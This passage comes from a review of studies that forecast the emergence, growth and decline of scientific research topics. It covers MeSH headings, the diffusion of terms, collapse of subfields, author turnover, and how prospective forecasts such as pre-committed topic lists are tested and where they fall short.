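| All headings | 1,279 | 315 | 101 | 68 | 795 (62%) | about 25% |

The category counts overlap slightly because a heading can belong to more than one category. New techniques did much better than new organisms, perhaps because researchers in many fields can use a technique. Events outside science also created lasting topics. Three of the four headings in the humanities category emerged and lasted. They named the September 11 attacks and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq.

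Lu and colleagues asked a microbiologist and a plant biologist why some organisms became popular. The two specialists said that these organisms cause disease or matter to the environment, farming, food or medicine. But they gave these reasons after the outcome was known, when reasons are easy to find. A better test would be to have specialists rate every new organism without seeing the paper counts.

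The numbers only partly support the explanation. The seven organisms that infect only humans had a median of 167 papers, compared with 44 for the 256 that cause no disease. But the 17 that infect both humans and other species had a median of only 31.

The extremes of the list also include false failures and false successes. Lu and colleagues name ten of the 26 headings that had no papers. Nine are enzymes, including "Nitrate Reductase (NADH)" and "Malate Dehydrogenase (NADP+)", and one is a genus of papillomaviruses. Editors probably added many of the enzyme headings to distinguish variants, while papers on the enzymes stayed under other headings. The most popular new heading was "Recognition (Psychology)", with 10,926 papers, ahead of "RNA Interference" (10,425) and "Quantum Dots" (7,914). Psychologists had studied recognition for decades, but the study's check for older papers can miss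 such a subject because the library seldom adds new headings to old papers.

### Predicting popularity from the nature of a topic

Lu and colleagues then tested whether the kind of topic predicts its popularity, without using growth or citations. They gave each heading three features:

- its broad category
- whether it had narrower headings when it entered the thesaurus
- its "clinical significance", meaning that at least one clinical trial in PubMed carried the heading

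The 614 headings with a trial had a median of 272 papers, compared with 45 for the 665 without one. Headings that had narrower headings from the start had a median of 77 papers, compared with 122 for the others, but this difference was no longer significant once the model included the other two features.

In this test, a heading succeeded if it ranked in the top quarter of its year's new headings by total papers up to 2019. A logistic regression estimated each heading's chance of success from its three features. Lu and colleagues made a separate forecast for each of a heading's first ten years, using only the trials published by that year. The counts in the table are calculated from their percentages, which are consistent with 328 successes among 1,278 headings.

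| Forecast | Flagged | Correct flags | Precision | Recall | CSI | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 252 | 125 | 50% | 38% | 27% | 74% |
| Year 3 | 357 | 172 | 48% | 52% | 34% | 73% |
| Year 6 | 486 | 234 | 48% | 71% | 40% | 73% |
| Year 10 | 574 | 255 | 44% | 78% | 39% | 69% |
| Flag everything | 1,278 | 328 | 26% | 100% | 26% | 26% |
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0% | 0% | 74% |

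Half of the model's first-year flags were correct, compared with a quarter expected by chance, but it missed most of the successes. By the sixth year, the CSI had risen because the model found far more of the successes, while its precision had hardly changed.

The improvement must come from clinical trials, because a heading's other two features are fixed when it enters the thesaurus. Of the 614 headings that ever had a trial, 80 (13%) had one by the year they entered, 318 (52%) within four years and 489 (80%) within eight. These percentages, calculated from the counts, are somewhat lower than those that Lu and colleagues report.

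Lu and colleagues regard clinical significance as a property of the concept itself, which a trial only reveals and a specialist might recognise sooner. This is plausible for a drug, but a topic with more papers is also more likely to include a trial, whatever its medical importance. If one paper in 100 on every topic reported a trial, a topic with 45 papers would have a 36% chance of including at least one, and a topic with 272 papers would have a 94% chance. Topics with a trial would then tend to be more popular even if medical importance had no effect on popularity.

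The outcome measure makes this problem worse because it counts all papers up to 2019, including those published before the forecast. By the sixth year, some of what the model predicts has already happened. For a heading from 2010, there were no later papers left to predict by the tenth year, because the data ended in 2019. A fairer test would count only papers published after the forecast date and compare the model with a simple ranking by the number of papers so far, which might do just as well.

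In Lu and colleagues' regression, headings with clinical significance had nine times the odds of success, though Lu and colleagues report that they were more than nine times as likely to succeed. If a heading without a trial has a 10% chance of success, nine times the odds gives a chance of about 50%, which is five times as high.

Like ETO, Lu and colleagues did not test their model on later years. They used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the headings into five groups and predicts each group with a model trained on the other four. Each group mixes headings from all ten years, so the model could learn from 2010 headings to predict the outcomes of 2001 headings. A stricter test would train the model on headings from 2001 to 2005, counting outcomes only up to the forecast date, and test it on headings from 2010. This would show whether the relationships the model learned still hold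 in later years.

### What a thesaurus leaves out

Even a complete list of headings omits most topics that never became popular, because editors never gave them a heading. Lu sees this screening as an advantage. It helps forecasters choosing among recognised concepts, but not those trying to find topics before they are recognised.

Lu and colleagues also excluded headings that the library had since deleted. Editors may delete a heading for many reasons, such as merging it with another, but one might be that hardly anyone used it. If so, the study left out some of the clearest failures. A researcher could avoid this by starting from the library's yearly lists of new headings and keeping every entry.

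PubMed's scope also makes some topics look unpopular when they are not. Lu points out that it covers medicine more heavily than subjects such as evolutionary biology, so headings in the less covered subjects have less chance of becoming popular. A plant with few papers in PubMed may have many in botanical journals.

Many headings are also too recent to judge, since 917 of the 1,279 entered in 2006 or later. Some of the 315 sustained topics may still fade, and some of the 795 that had "not yet emerged" may still emerge. *Astragalus gummifer*, added in 2002, had no papers until 2014. Judging every heading at the same age, such as ten years after entry, would at least make the groups comparable.

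### Following ideas from their first use

Researchers can search the text of papers for new topics that never became popular. In *Beyond Citations*, Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) searched the titles and abstracts of 75 million papers published from 1901 to 2023 for words and phrases that had never appeared before. They judged novelty only against earlier papers, so an idea's later success could not affect whether it counted as new. They then counted the later papers that used each new word or phrase. Fewer than 1% of the papers that reused a new phrase cited the paper that introduced it, so citation counts would have missed most of them.

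Most new phrases were rarely reused. Among the 27 million new noun phrases that at least one later paper reused, the median had only two reuses and 95% had 34 or fewer. By contrast, three quarters of the MeSH headings that Lu and colleagues followed had at least 36 papers. The comparison is rough, because many new phrases are just new wordings, and a heading gathers papers that use different names for the same concept. Still, it suggests that most MeSH headings that never became popular were used more than nearly all new phrases.

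Arts and colleagues also left out phrases that appeared only once, so their data omit ideas that nobody took up. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) sets a higher minimum and drops terms found in fewer than ten papers. It then keeps those whose users tend to cite one founding paper, based on a score that rises with the number of citing papers. One cut-off left 362,282 concepts and a stricter one left 19,193. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026), which tracks the birth and death of ideas in AI research, counts an idea as new only when it first enters a set of stable ideas. An idea that vanished before then would count as neither born nor dead.

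Such minimums can change what an early sign appears to mean. In the invented example, suppose that a list leaves out 500 of the 540 failures that started slowly, because too few papers mention them. The base rate of success on the list is then 20% (100 of 500 topics). Fast starters still succeed 18% of the time, but 20 of the 60 remaining slow starters succeed, or 33%. A researcher using this list would conclude that early growth is a bad sign, although among all 1,000 topics, fast starters succeed at nearly twice the base rate of 10%.

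The most detailed study of how new ideas spread, *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science* (Cheng, Smith and colleagues, 2023), also has a high minimum for including a term. It followed 56,540 terms, extracted by a program, through the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million papers in the Web of Science. The terms first appeared in 1993 or later, and the study followed them to 2016. For each term and year, a regression predicted how many papers would use the term the following year.

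According to Arts and colleagues, the study included only phrases that appeared at least 120 times, which only 1.6% of new noun phrases do. The program also learned to recognise phrases partly from Wikipedia and later papers, which may favour ideas that had already succeeded. The study therefore compares great successes with modest ones. On average, 21 papers used a term in the following year, but "smartphone" and "gene ontology" eventually appeared in 900 to 1,450 papers a year.

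The minimum of 120 uses also affects old and recent terms differently. A term from 1993 had 24 years to reach it, while one from 2013 had only four, so the recent terms in the sample must have spread quickly. Cheng and colleagues found that later terms spread slightly faster and attributed this to the growth of the database, but the minimum could produce the same pattern.

They tested six characteristics of each term's use. The last column shows how the next year's number of papers changes when one characteristic is one standard deviation higher and the others stay the same.

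| Characteristic | How Cheng and colleagues measure it | Papers next year |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent meaning | The term appears with the same other terms as the year before | +53% |
| Fit with a research area | Those other terms are close to one another in meaning | +25% |
| Links to central concepts | Those other terms are prominent in science | +15% |
| Prominent authors | The term's authors are central in networks of co-authors | +5% |
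| Loyal authors | The previous year's authors keep using the term at a similar rate | +2% |
| Close-knit authors | Many of its authors have written papers together | −15% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that an idea spreads when its meaning settles, it fits existing research and it reaches groups of researchers who do not already work together. A model using only a term's age and starting year explained 51% of the variation in the number of papers, and adding six characteristics raised this to 75%.

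Some of these characteristics may only reflect how popular a term already is, just as the clinical trials may in the study of headings. A term with two papers a year will have different neighbours each year by chance, while a term with 500 will keep much the same ones. If only three regular collaborators use a term, every pair of its authors has worked together, which is practically impossible for a term with 1,000 authors. The regression controls for a term's age, field and much else, but not for its number of papers in the current year. Adding that number would show how much the six characteristics improve a forecast beyond what current popularity predicts.

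The characteristics also help forecasters least when a term is new, which is when they most need help. An increase of one standard deviation in consistency adds one to three papers a year during a term's first seven years, and about 15 a year once the term is more than 20 years old. Cheng and colleagues suggest that chance plays a larger part early on, before an idea is established. The same percentage increase also amounts to more papers when a term is already widely used.

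Berkes and Gaetani (2026), in *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas*, followed each concept for ten years, so that older concepts did not have more time to spread. They found between 1,000 and 1,700 new concepts a year in PubMed abstracts from 1980 to 2009. They counted a concept only if it appeared in a medical thesaurus and at least three papers adopted it. Using the thesaurus adds some hindsight, because its editors could include terms after they had become established.

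Berkes and Gaetani measured how widely each concept spread by comparing the meaning of the abstracts that introduced it with that of the abstracts that adopted it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than those from 1980. They argue that new ideas build on ever deeper knowledge, so researchers describe them in more specialised language that outsiders find hard to follow. They compared concepts with similar numbers of adopting papers, so their result does not mean that newer ideas attract fewer papers.

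In the study by Cheng and colleagues, a term gained about 32% more papers the following year for each standard deviation increase in its spread across disciplines. If ideas now travel less far between fields, a model trained on concepts from the 1980s may overestimate how far new ones will spread and underestimate topics that grow within a single field.

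## Which popular topics last and which fade

Few forecasting studies test whether popularity lasts. In Lu and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the new MeSH headings that became popular stayed popular. The other evidence on which topics last comes from studies of how topics age, who cites them and who works on them.

### The chance of another peak

Klavans and colleagues noted the year in which each research community had its highest share of all papers up to then, and checked whether that share reached a new high the following year.

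| Years since peak | Communities in 2011 | New peak in 2012 | Communities in 2017 | New peak in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,663 | 31.4% | 10,491 | 31.1% |
| 1 | 7,884 | 21.2% | 7,628 | 21.1% |
| 2 | 6,503 | 13.8% | 6,569 | 14.6% |
| 3 | 5,647 | 10.7% | 5,669 | 10.7% |
| 4 | 5,579 | 8.5% | 6,528 | 8.5% |
| 5 | 5,744 | 6.2% | 6,586 | 7.0% |
| More than 5 | 47,532 | 3.9% | 48,905 | 3.9% |

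The figures for 2012 come from the older map and those for 2018 from the newer one, yet they are almost identical.

The 31% lies between the predictions of two simple models. If a community's share only fluctuated around a constant level, each of the 17 years from 1996 to 2012 would be equally likely to hold the record. The chance of a new peak in 2012 would then be 1 in 17, or 6%, however recent the last peak was. If the share instead moved up or down at random from wherever it stood, a community at its peak would have a 50% chance of a new peak the next year. Growth therefore tends to continue, but part of a typical peak is temporary.

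The 69% that set no new peak are not all fading, because the table groups communities that slip 2% below their record with those that shrink by half. Old communities can also recover. Those whose peak was more than five years past set about 1,850 of the roughly 9,200 new peaks in 2012, because there are so many of them. Few of these recoveries can have been large, since old communities almost never grew exceptionally.

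### S-curves, waves and bursts

Forecasters often assume that a topic follows an S-curve, in which the number of papers rises slowly at first, then faster, then levels off near a ceiling. In the logistic version, the number grows each year by about r × n × (1 − n/K), where n is the current number of papers, r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling.

A topic's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data. Suppose two topics start with 5 papers a year and an early growth rate of 0.5, but one has a ceiling of 200 papers a year and the other 2,000. After four years they have 32 and 36 papers a year, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

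An S-curve forecast also depends on whether the curve describes the yearly number of papers or the cumulative total. If the yearly number follows the curve, it levels off and the topic stays popular indefinitely. If the cumulative total follows it, the yearly number rises until half of all the papers have appeared, then falls back towards zero.

*Deeper into innovation forecasting* (2015) questions whether S-curves are typical. It cites evidence that most fields grow in sudden bursts, in some cases a hundredfold in about a year. Scientists moving in from neighbouring fields might cause these bursts, but yearly paper counts are too coarse to show whether they do. If bursts are typical, a method that waits for several years of growth will find a topic only after most of its growth has happened.

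Singh, Barme and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a common shape in 1.46 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv up to 2018. Authors choose subject tags for their papers from a fixed list, and each of the 175 tags counted as a field. Singh and colleagues fitted each field's yearly share of all papers with a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly and falls slowly:

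G(t) = (1/β) × e^(−z) × e^(−e^(−z)), where z = (t − α)/β

Here t is the time since the field's first paper, α is the time of the peak, and β sets how stretched out the curve is. A field with a β of 4 years takes about 4 years to rise from half its peak share to the peak. It falls back to half about 6 years after the peak and to a tenth about 13 years after it. 63% of the area under the curve lies after the peak. The 2022 journal version of *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields* compares this shape to an epidemic, in which researchers catch an idea from one another.

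The curve fitted 66 of 72 fields, but Singh and colleagues had already excluded 103 others by requiring at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it. These rules remove fields that were still growing in 2018 and fields that had a second wave, so the result cannot show that fields generally rise and fall. A good fit was also easy to achieve, because they counted any fit that a statistical test could not reject, and a test on fewer than 35 yearly values will reject only a poor match.

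A falling share of arXiv papers doesn't necessarily mean falling popularity. High-energy physicists were the first to use the server, so their share fell as mathematicians and computer scientists joined. The total number of papers also doubled about every six years. At that rate, a field with a β above about 8.5 years would lose share after its peak, but its number of papers would still grow every year.

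Singh and colleagues also found that papers averaged two authors in the earliest stage and 4.5 in the last. Citations per paper were highest before the peak, which could be an early sign of a turning point, though nobody has tested it as a forecast. Early authors seemed to be younger, having published only 8% of their papers, compared with 60% for late authors. This may be an artefact, because Singh and colleagues could follow only authors with an ORCID, an identifier introduced in 2012. Anyone who published in the 1990s and later registered for one must have had a long career ahead of them.

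*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* uses an S-curve combined with a decline to describe how many ideas, defined as nouns in abstracts, were in steady use in computer science each year. After each major advance in AI, the number approached a higher ceiling, then fell below it. The fall was modest after the image-recognition model AlexNet (2012) and severe after the Transformer design (2017), which suggests that cycles are becoming shorter and sharper. The number has begun to fall in the current cycle too, but the data come from a December 2025 snapshot, so late indexing could explain that.

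Chavalarias and Cointet (2013), in *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, found that a field's density, meaning how strongly its terms are linked, correlates with its short-term survival. In the typical life cycle they describe, a field becomes more cohesive after it emerges, then renews itself by splitting or merging with others.

### Methods, results and background

The way researchers write about a topic may show whether it has room to grow. In *Predicting the Rise and Fall of Scientific Topics*, Prabhakaran, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) trained a program on 83,559 abstracts with author-labelled sections. It could then sort the sentences of other abstracts into seven roles, such as background, method and result, with 87% accuracy.

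One study covered 2.4 million abstracts from 1991 to 2010 in biochemistry, neuroscience, applied physics and physical chemistry. A topic model found 500 topics in each field, and a clustering program grouped them by whether their popularity grew, declined or stayed flat.

Topics that appeared mainly as results tended to decline, while those that appeared as methods or data tended to grow. Research on opioid drugs, for example, often appeared as a result or background in the early 1990s and then declined. Stem cell research took on these roles only towards 2010, after years of growth. Prabhakaran and colleagues suggest that a topic peaks when it produces the most results, while a method still has new uses ahead.

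Using only the first five years of data, their model predicted whether a topic would grow or decline with 72.1% accuracy. Always predicting the more common outcome across all topics would have been right 56.1% of the time, but a fairer baseline would predict the more common outcome in each field. That outcome covered 56.3% of topics in biochemistry, 56.6% in neuroscience, 74.3% in physical chemistry and 81.6% in applied physics. The pooled figure is lower than all four, so growth must have been more common in some fields and decline in others. If the fields contributed equal numbers of topics, the field-specific baseline would have been right about 67% of the time. The model may have gained some of its accuracy by recognising the field, since abstracts in physics and biology differ in structure.

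Prabhakaran and colleagues give results by field only for an easier test, in which the model also had data from the last five years. It outperformed a baseline that always predicts the more common outcome by 25 percentage points in biochemistry, 18 in neuroscience, 8 in physical chemistry and 2 in applied physics. The roles therefore carry information in at least two fields.

The five-year forecast was also easier than a real one because it left out flat topics, which made up 329 of the 500 in physical chemistry, and a real forecaster would not know in advance which topics those were. The topic model also used papers from all 20 years, including the years being forecast. Yu, Pan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Concept-based Research Trends with Rhetorical Framing*, later applied the approach to individual concepts, hoping for more accurate predictions.

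Yan (2014), in *Research dynamics*, found that rising topics in library and information science tended to concentrate between 2001 and 2011, while declining ones tended to dilute. The study describes changes during the rise or fall, so it doesn't show that dilution comes before decline. A topic whose work spreads across several successors may not have failed. For example, the research community on editing images with generative adversarial networks split into four as its subject developed.

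### Narrow audiences and sudden collapse

A topic may be more likely to collapse if only a small circle of researchers uses its findings. Kang, Danziger and colleagues (2025), in *Limited diffusion of scientific knowledge forecasts collapse*, tested this on 28,504 biomedical subfields. They built each subfield from one paper by an elite scientist and the papers that PubMed's software ranked as most similar to it.

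They defined a collapse in three steps:

1. For each year, subtract the subfield's citations two years earlier from its citations that year.
2. Express the change in standard deviations from the subfield's own average, so that large and small subfields are comparable.
3. Count a collapse if the change is among the lowest 0.5% of all values and later changes are negative on average. Exclude subfields whose citations peaked in 2019, the last year of data.

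By this rule, 4,480 subfields (15.7%) collapsed. Kang and colleagues measured how far a subfield's findings had spread as the average distance between its papers and the papers that cited them. They calculated this distance on two maps, one that places papers close together if their authors belong to the same network of collaborators, and one based on MeSH terms.

The tenth of subfields that had spread least across groups of collaborators avoided collapse by age 20 in 77.5% of cases, compared with 90.9% for the tenth that had spread most. Spread across groups of people mattered more than spread across subjects. Kang and colleagues suggest that close-knit groups share assumptions and methods, so outsiders may fail to reproduce their findings. Similarly, Cheng and colleagues found that terms gain fewer papers when many of their users have coauthored papers with each other.

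Kang and colleagues' main example is a 2002 paper on regenerating heart muscle with stem cells. It received 55% of its citations in its first five years, but its findings did not spread further, and journals later retracted more than 30 papers from this line of research. A 2000 paper on cancer immunotherapy received only 12% of its citations in its first five years but gradually reached more distant groups, and the research won a Nobel Prize in 2018. They chose these two cases because the outcomes were famous, so the cases illustrate the idea but don't test it.

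Limited spread only weakly predicts whether a subfield will collapse in any one year. The odds of collapse are 74% higher for a subfield whose spread is one standard deviation below average than for one whose spread is one standard deviation above. But only about 0.34% of subfields collapse in a given year, so the annual risk would rise from about 0.26% to 0.45%. The analysis also includes some hindsight, because Kang and colleagues drew the maps from papers up to 2019 and judged each change against the subfield's whole history.

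Collapse was also measured by citations rather than papers, so researchers can continue to publish on a collapsed subfield. In the 2023 preprint, Kang and colleagues report that more than 80% of collapsed subfields received new grants after the collapse, with a median of six. Funding fell more slowly after the collapse than it had risen before. Researchers who had published in a subfield shortly before it collapsed wrote fewer papers over the next five and ten years than those who had entered earlier. Part of this gap may reflect seniority, since the earlier entrants had more time to establish themselves.

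### How the odds change over time

A topic's chance of declining also depends on the period. In Gracia's PubMed data, topics were more than four times as likely to shrink after 2022 as after 2017, partly because of the COVID-19 literature.

A warning sign could be just as predictive in 2022 as in 2017, yet the flagged topics could face a very different risk. If it doubled a topic's risk of shrinking in both years, 7% of the flagged topics would have shrunk after 2017 and 32% after 2022. A funder who relied on the 2017 rate would have greatly underestimated the risk in 2022.

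Topics that shrink often shrink a lot. Among 120 topics picked at random from Gracia's shortlist of promising topics, an average of 19.8 lost at least 20% of their yearly papers, 15.1 lost at least 30%, and 9.5 lost at least half. This suggests that topics can collapse suddenly as well as fade slowly.

Researchers can easily overestimate how well a method predicts such collapses. Gracia once tested a revision of the company's program using data up to 2025 for every forecast date, so forecasts for topics from 2021 could draw on data showing the later decline of COVID-19 research. When Gracia repeated the test without the later data, the revision performed far worse than the version it was meant to improve, almost entirely because of the pandemic years.

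Strong early interest did not predict survival in Gracia's test of drug molecules either. Whether a drug succeeds often depends on clinical trials that have not yet produced results when early interest forms.

### Researchers who enter and leave

The growth score of Klavans and colleagues had no indicator of researchers joining or leaving a community. They suggest that the ages of newcomers and of those who stop publishing might give warning of a mass entry or exit. In their graphene example, many researchers moved to graphene after 2004 from related subjects such as carbon nanotubes, and many of the communities they left began to decline. Growth in one topic can therefore cause decline in another, and a forecaster who studies each topic separately would miss this.

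*Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) reports rapid turnover among computer science researchers. The number of active authors in arXiv's computer science section nearly doubled between 2021 and 2025, yet more than half of the 2021 authors published nothing there in 2025. The number of new and returning authors was 57% larger than the net increase because it also made up for the authors who left.

Losing 57 of 100 authors in four years is a loss of about 19% a year. At that rate, a topic that stopped attracting newcomers would lose a third of its authors in two years, so its popularity could fall quickly. The actual rate for a topic may be higher or lower, because these figures cover a whole discipline and some of the missing authors may have published elsewhere.

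About 71% of newcomers whose first paper had an established co-author published again within three years, compared with about 52% of newcomers who started without one. These rates are inferred from the reported difference of 19 percentage points and ratio of 1.37. The difference might help predict whether a topic will keep its new authors, but it contrasts with the results on close-knit groups. A topic may need both insiders, who help keep newcomers, and outsiders, who help spread its findings.

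*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* counts 918,862 occasions on which an author's main subfield changed between AI, systems and theory. Of these moves, 53.8% ended in AI, and mid-career researchers were the most likely to move there. Up to half of all moves could have ended in AI even if it had gained and lost equal numbers of authors, so the 53.8% share implies a net gain of at least about 70,000 moves over 36 years, and the true gain may be much larger. Some moves may also be accidental, since an author with two or three papers a year can change main subfield because of one paper.

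*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) proposes an indicator of how much authors change topics. It is zero if the mix of topics in each author's papers stays the same from one period to the next, and rises as the mix changes. The indicator does not distinguish between researchers arriving and leaving. It also covers only the top 3,000 authors in each subfield, which probably leaves out most newcomers.

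Forecasting a topic's decline would require linking these movements to its later popularity. *Tracing individual knowledge trajectories in a changing field* (2026) notes that quantitative studies usually follow either careers or fields, and seldom both. Murdick and Klavans have since included the rate at which authors leave in a model, but their model predicts citations per paper. Whether departures, or a shortage of newcomers, can predict a fall in the number of papers remains untested.

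## How well forecasts have held up against later outcomes

Most of the scores in the earlier sections come from retrospective tests, in which researchers already knew the outcomes when they built the method. Such a test can be fair if the method uses only what a forecaster could have known on the forecast date, but later information gets in easily and is hard to notice. A prospective test avoids this problem because researchers make the forecast before the outcome exists. These tests take years, and few researchers have run one.

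### How later information gets into a forecast

Later citations can leak into a test of forecasts by shaping the topics themselves, as they did on the 2018 map by Klavans and colleagues. Forecasts from 2014 had a precision of 38% across all nine fields on that map, compared with 35% on the 2012 map, which used no later citations. But more communities succeeded on the 2018 map (5.4%, compared with 3.8%), so its flagged communities were about seven times as likely to succeed as an average community, while those on the 2012 map were about nine times as likely. Leakage therefore didn't clearly help, though the comparison can't isolate its effect because the 2018 map also used a better clustering algorithm.

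Researchers can also draw their criteria from topics they know succeeded. Khanbayov and Kurban identified what the early growth of five famous topics in artificial intelligence (AI) had in common and turned this into criteria for finding the next ones. Three of the five surged between 2023 and 2025, the same years they used to test the criteria. These were large language models, diffusion models (which generate images by removing noise) and 3D Gaussian splatting (a way to reconstruct scenes from photographs).

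When a program is tested on past years, it can use data from the years it is supposed to predict unless someone removes them. This happened in Gracia's test of a revised program, which had data showing the decline of COVID-19 research when it picked topics for 2021. Gracia found the error on 1 September 2026, after committing to a forecast for 2028 made with the faulty revision.

Language models pose a newer problem because their training data may include the outcome. In *BackTrend*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked models to identify early signs of AI topics using only evidence from before 2024. They could filter the papers that a model searched but couldn't remove what it had learned from later text, so they treat the scores of models that relied on memory as optimistic.

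Choosing among methods after seeing their scores gives a smaller advantage of the same kind. On an earlier version of Gracia's benchmark, the best combination of methods chosen this way succeeded on 88 of 120 picks, compared with 82 when the same procedure chose without seeing the scores.

### A test on five AI conferences

Khanbayov and Kurban tested their criteria on 223 keywords that each had at least ten papers in 2022 at five AI conferences. They flagged a topic if it met four conditions in 2022:

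- It had first reached three papers a year within the previous three years.
- Its yearly number of papers had grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the two latest yearly steps.
- It had appeared at three or more of the five conferences.
- It had between 5 and 300 papers that year.

A topic succeeded if it had at least three times as many papers in any year from 2023 to 2025 as in 2022.

| | Tripled | Did not triple | Total |
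|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 19 | 52 | 71 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 141 | 152 |
| Total | 30 | 193 | 223 |

Of the 71 flags, 19 were correct, a precision of 27%. The criteria caught 19 of the 30 successes, a recall of 63%, and the critical success index (CSI) was 23% (19 of 82). With a base rate of 13.5%, 71 random flags would have included nine or ten successes, so the criteria found about twice as many as expected by chance. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck alone.

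The more serious doubt concerns hindsight. Khanbayov and Kurban set their numerical thresholds using only data from 2017 to 2021, which removes part of the problem. But they chose what to measure after looking at cases such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which emerged as a conference topic only in 2024, so a forecaster in 2022 could not have learned from it. They also compared the criteria only with the base rate. Comparing them with a forecast that simply flagged the 71 fastest-growing topics in 2022 would have been a harder test and shown whether the other three conditions improved the forecasts.

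The conferences' 2.3-fold growth also makes the outcome rule looser than it looks, and the rule favours topics that peaked late. A topic that tripled its paper count by 2025 needed only a 1.3-fold rise in its share of all papers. A topic that peaked in 2023 needed a 2.2-fold rise, because total papers had grown by only 39% by then.

This also affects the false flags. Khanbayov and Kurban say that most of the 52 topics had grown fast by 2022 and then levelled off. Their examples are federated learning (which trains a model on many devices without pooling their data) and causal inference, which both peaked at 2.5 times their 2022 level, contrastive learning (2.1 times) and offline reinforcement learning (1.6 times). But federated learning and causal inference grew faster than the conferences, whichever year they peaked. Their shares at their peaks were at least 10% higher than in 2022, so the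 rule counted them as failures while they were still gaining ground.

Two of the 11 successful topics that the forecast missed were interpretability, which grew 4.4-fold, and generative models, which grew 4.8-fold. Both were in use before 2020, so they failed the recency condition, which excludes any older topic that revives, however strong its recent growth.

Some successes may also have been counted twice, because Khanbayov and Kurban's list of the 20 most popular topics has separate entries for "large language model" and "large language models", and for "diffusion model" and "diffusion models".

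Applied to 2025, the four conditions flag 126 topics. Khanbayov and Kurban single out five to watch from 2026 to 2028:

- reasoning and test-time compute, in which a model does more computation before it answers
- agentic AI, meaning systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps
- multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text
- retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers
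- world models, which learn to predict how an environment will change

They also discuss state space models, an alternative to the standard language model design, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's internal parts produce its answers. The table shows how many papers each of the five topics would need in a single year by 2028 to succeed under the same rule.

| Topic | Papers in 2024 | Papers in 2025 | Papers needed |
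|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 47 | 216 | 648 |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | 22 | 97 | 291 |
| Multimodal language models | 12 | 67 | 201 |
| Agents (one of several labels) | 12 | 51 | 153 |
| World models | 10 | 40 | 120 |

Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that reasoning could reach 500 or more papers a year by 2026 or 2027, but 500 would not satisfy their rule. If precision stayed at 27%, about 34 of the 126 flagged topics would triple their paper counts. Precision would probably be lower if the conferences grew more slowly than they did after 2022, because each topic would need a larger rise in its share of papers to triple.

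### Lists fixed in advance

Gracia proposes a procedure to keep forecasters from adjusting a forecast once the outcome begins to show. Before the outcome exists, the forecaster fixes the forecast date, the list of candidate topics, the outcome rule, and the comparison with random picks from the same candidates. The forecast is always a list of 20 topics, because a forecaster who could keep adding topics would eventually include a success. The score includes both the topics that succeeded and those that shrank.

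To prove that the list has not changed, Gracia uses a standard function to turn the file into a short code, which would be different if even one character of the file changed. Gracia then records the code in the Bitcoin blockchain, a dated public ledger that is practically impossible to rewrite. Once the list is published, anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches. A match proves that the list existed on the recorded date, but it doesn't show whether the list was any good.

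Gracia first applied the outcome rule and the comparison with chance retrospectively to the company's own program, using 20 picks for each year from 2017 to 2022. A topic counted as a success if it tripled and reached 100 papers a year, and as shrinking if it fell by at least 30%.

| Picks (120 in all) | Succeeded | Shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from all tracked topics (on average) | 1.8 | 10.3 |
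| Random, from the program's candidates (on average) | 26.7 | 15.1 |
| The program | 85 | 3 |
| Perfect foresight | 114 | 0 |

The program's 71% precision is very high for an outcome this rare. To reach it, the program first narrows PubMed's topics to a shortlist, where random picks succeed 15 times as often as among all tracked topics. It then ranks the shortlist, which raises the success rate another 3.2-fold. Outsiders can't examine either step because the company keeps the program and shortlist secret, although Gracia offers to show the 120 picks under an agreement.

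Gracia also developed the program over months while knowing how these 120 picks would turn out. When Gracia shuffled the outcomes, the best method reached 47 successes, which suggests that luck in choosing among simple methods can't explain a score of 85. But that test covers only the catalogue of methods Gracia tried, and the program combines several parts with 20 fixed constants. Gracia reports fixing the constants before their trials, but hindsight could still have influenced the program's design.

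The 85 successes also include repeats, because a topic could appear on the list in several years. Only 59 topics remained after Gracia merged equivalent names. Gracia also found that two versions of the program written to the same specification produced the same total but differed on 17 of the successful names, so the overall success rate may be more dependable than any individual pick.

The program's advantage over random picks shrank when Gracia rescored its picks for 2017 to 2021 after four years instead of three. Its successes fell from 72 to 67 out of 100, so a few topics had dropped back below three times their starting level in the extra year. The average for random picks rose from about 23 to 27. The program still did 2.5 times as well as chance, but this comparison is the only hint of how long its successes last.

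The lists' recall, meaning the share of the shortlist's successes that they caught, is unpublished. Gracia reports that extending the lists from 20 topics to 60 nearly doubled it, so the original lists caught at most slightly more than half of the successes. The extra 40 topics succeeded less often than the first 20, but more often than random picks.

The better evidence will come from six lists that Gracia has fixed but not yet revealed.

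| List | Forecast date | Date fixed | Program | Result due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 30 June 2025 | 1 September 2026 | Four other versions | Early 2029 |
| 5 | 30 June 2025 | 7 October 2026 | The version that scored 85 | Early 2029 |
| 6 | 30 June 2026 | 7 October 2026 | The same version, with newer data | Early 2030 |

A forecaster could commit to many lists in advance and later publicise only the best. To guard against this, Gracia stated beforehand that only lists 5 and 6 test the version that produced the retrospective result. List 2 uses a revision whose test had included data from after the forecast date, and Gracia has not removed it.

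One weakness of the first five lists is that Gracia fixed them 14 to 15 months after their forecast date, when the papers of 2025 had already appeared. The program uses nothing dated after June 2025, but its developer could have read later papers. Gracia fixed list 6 only three months after its forecast date.

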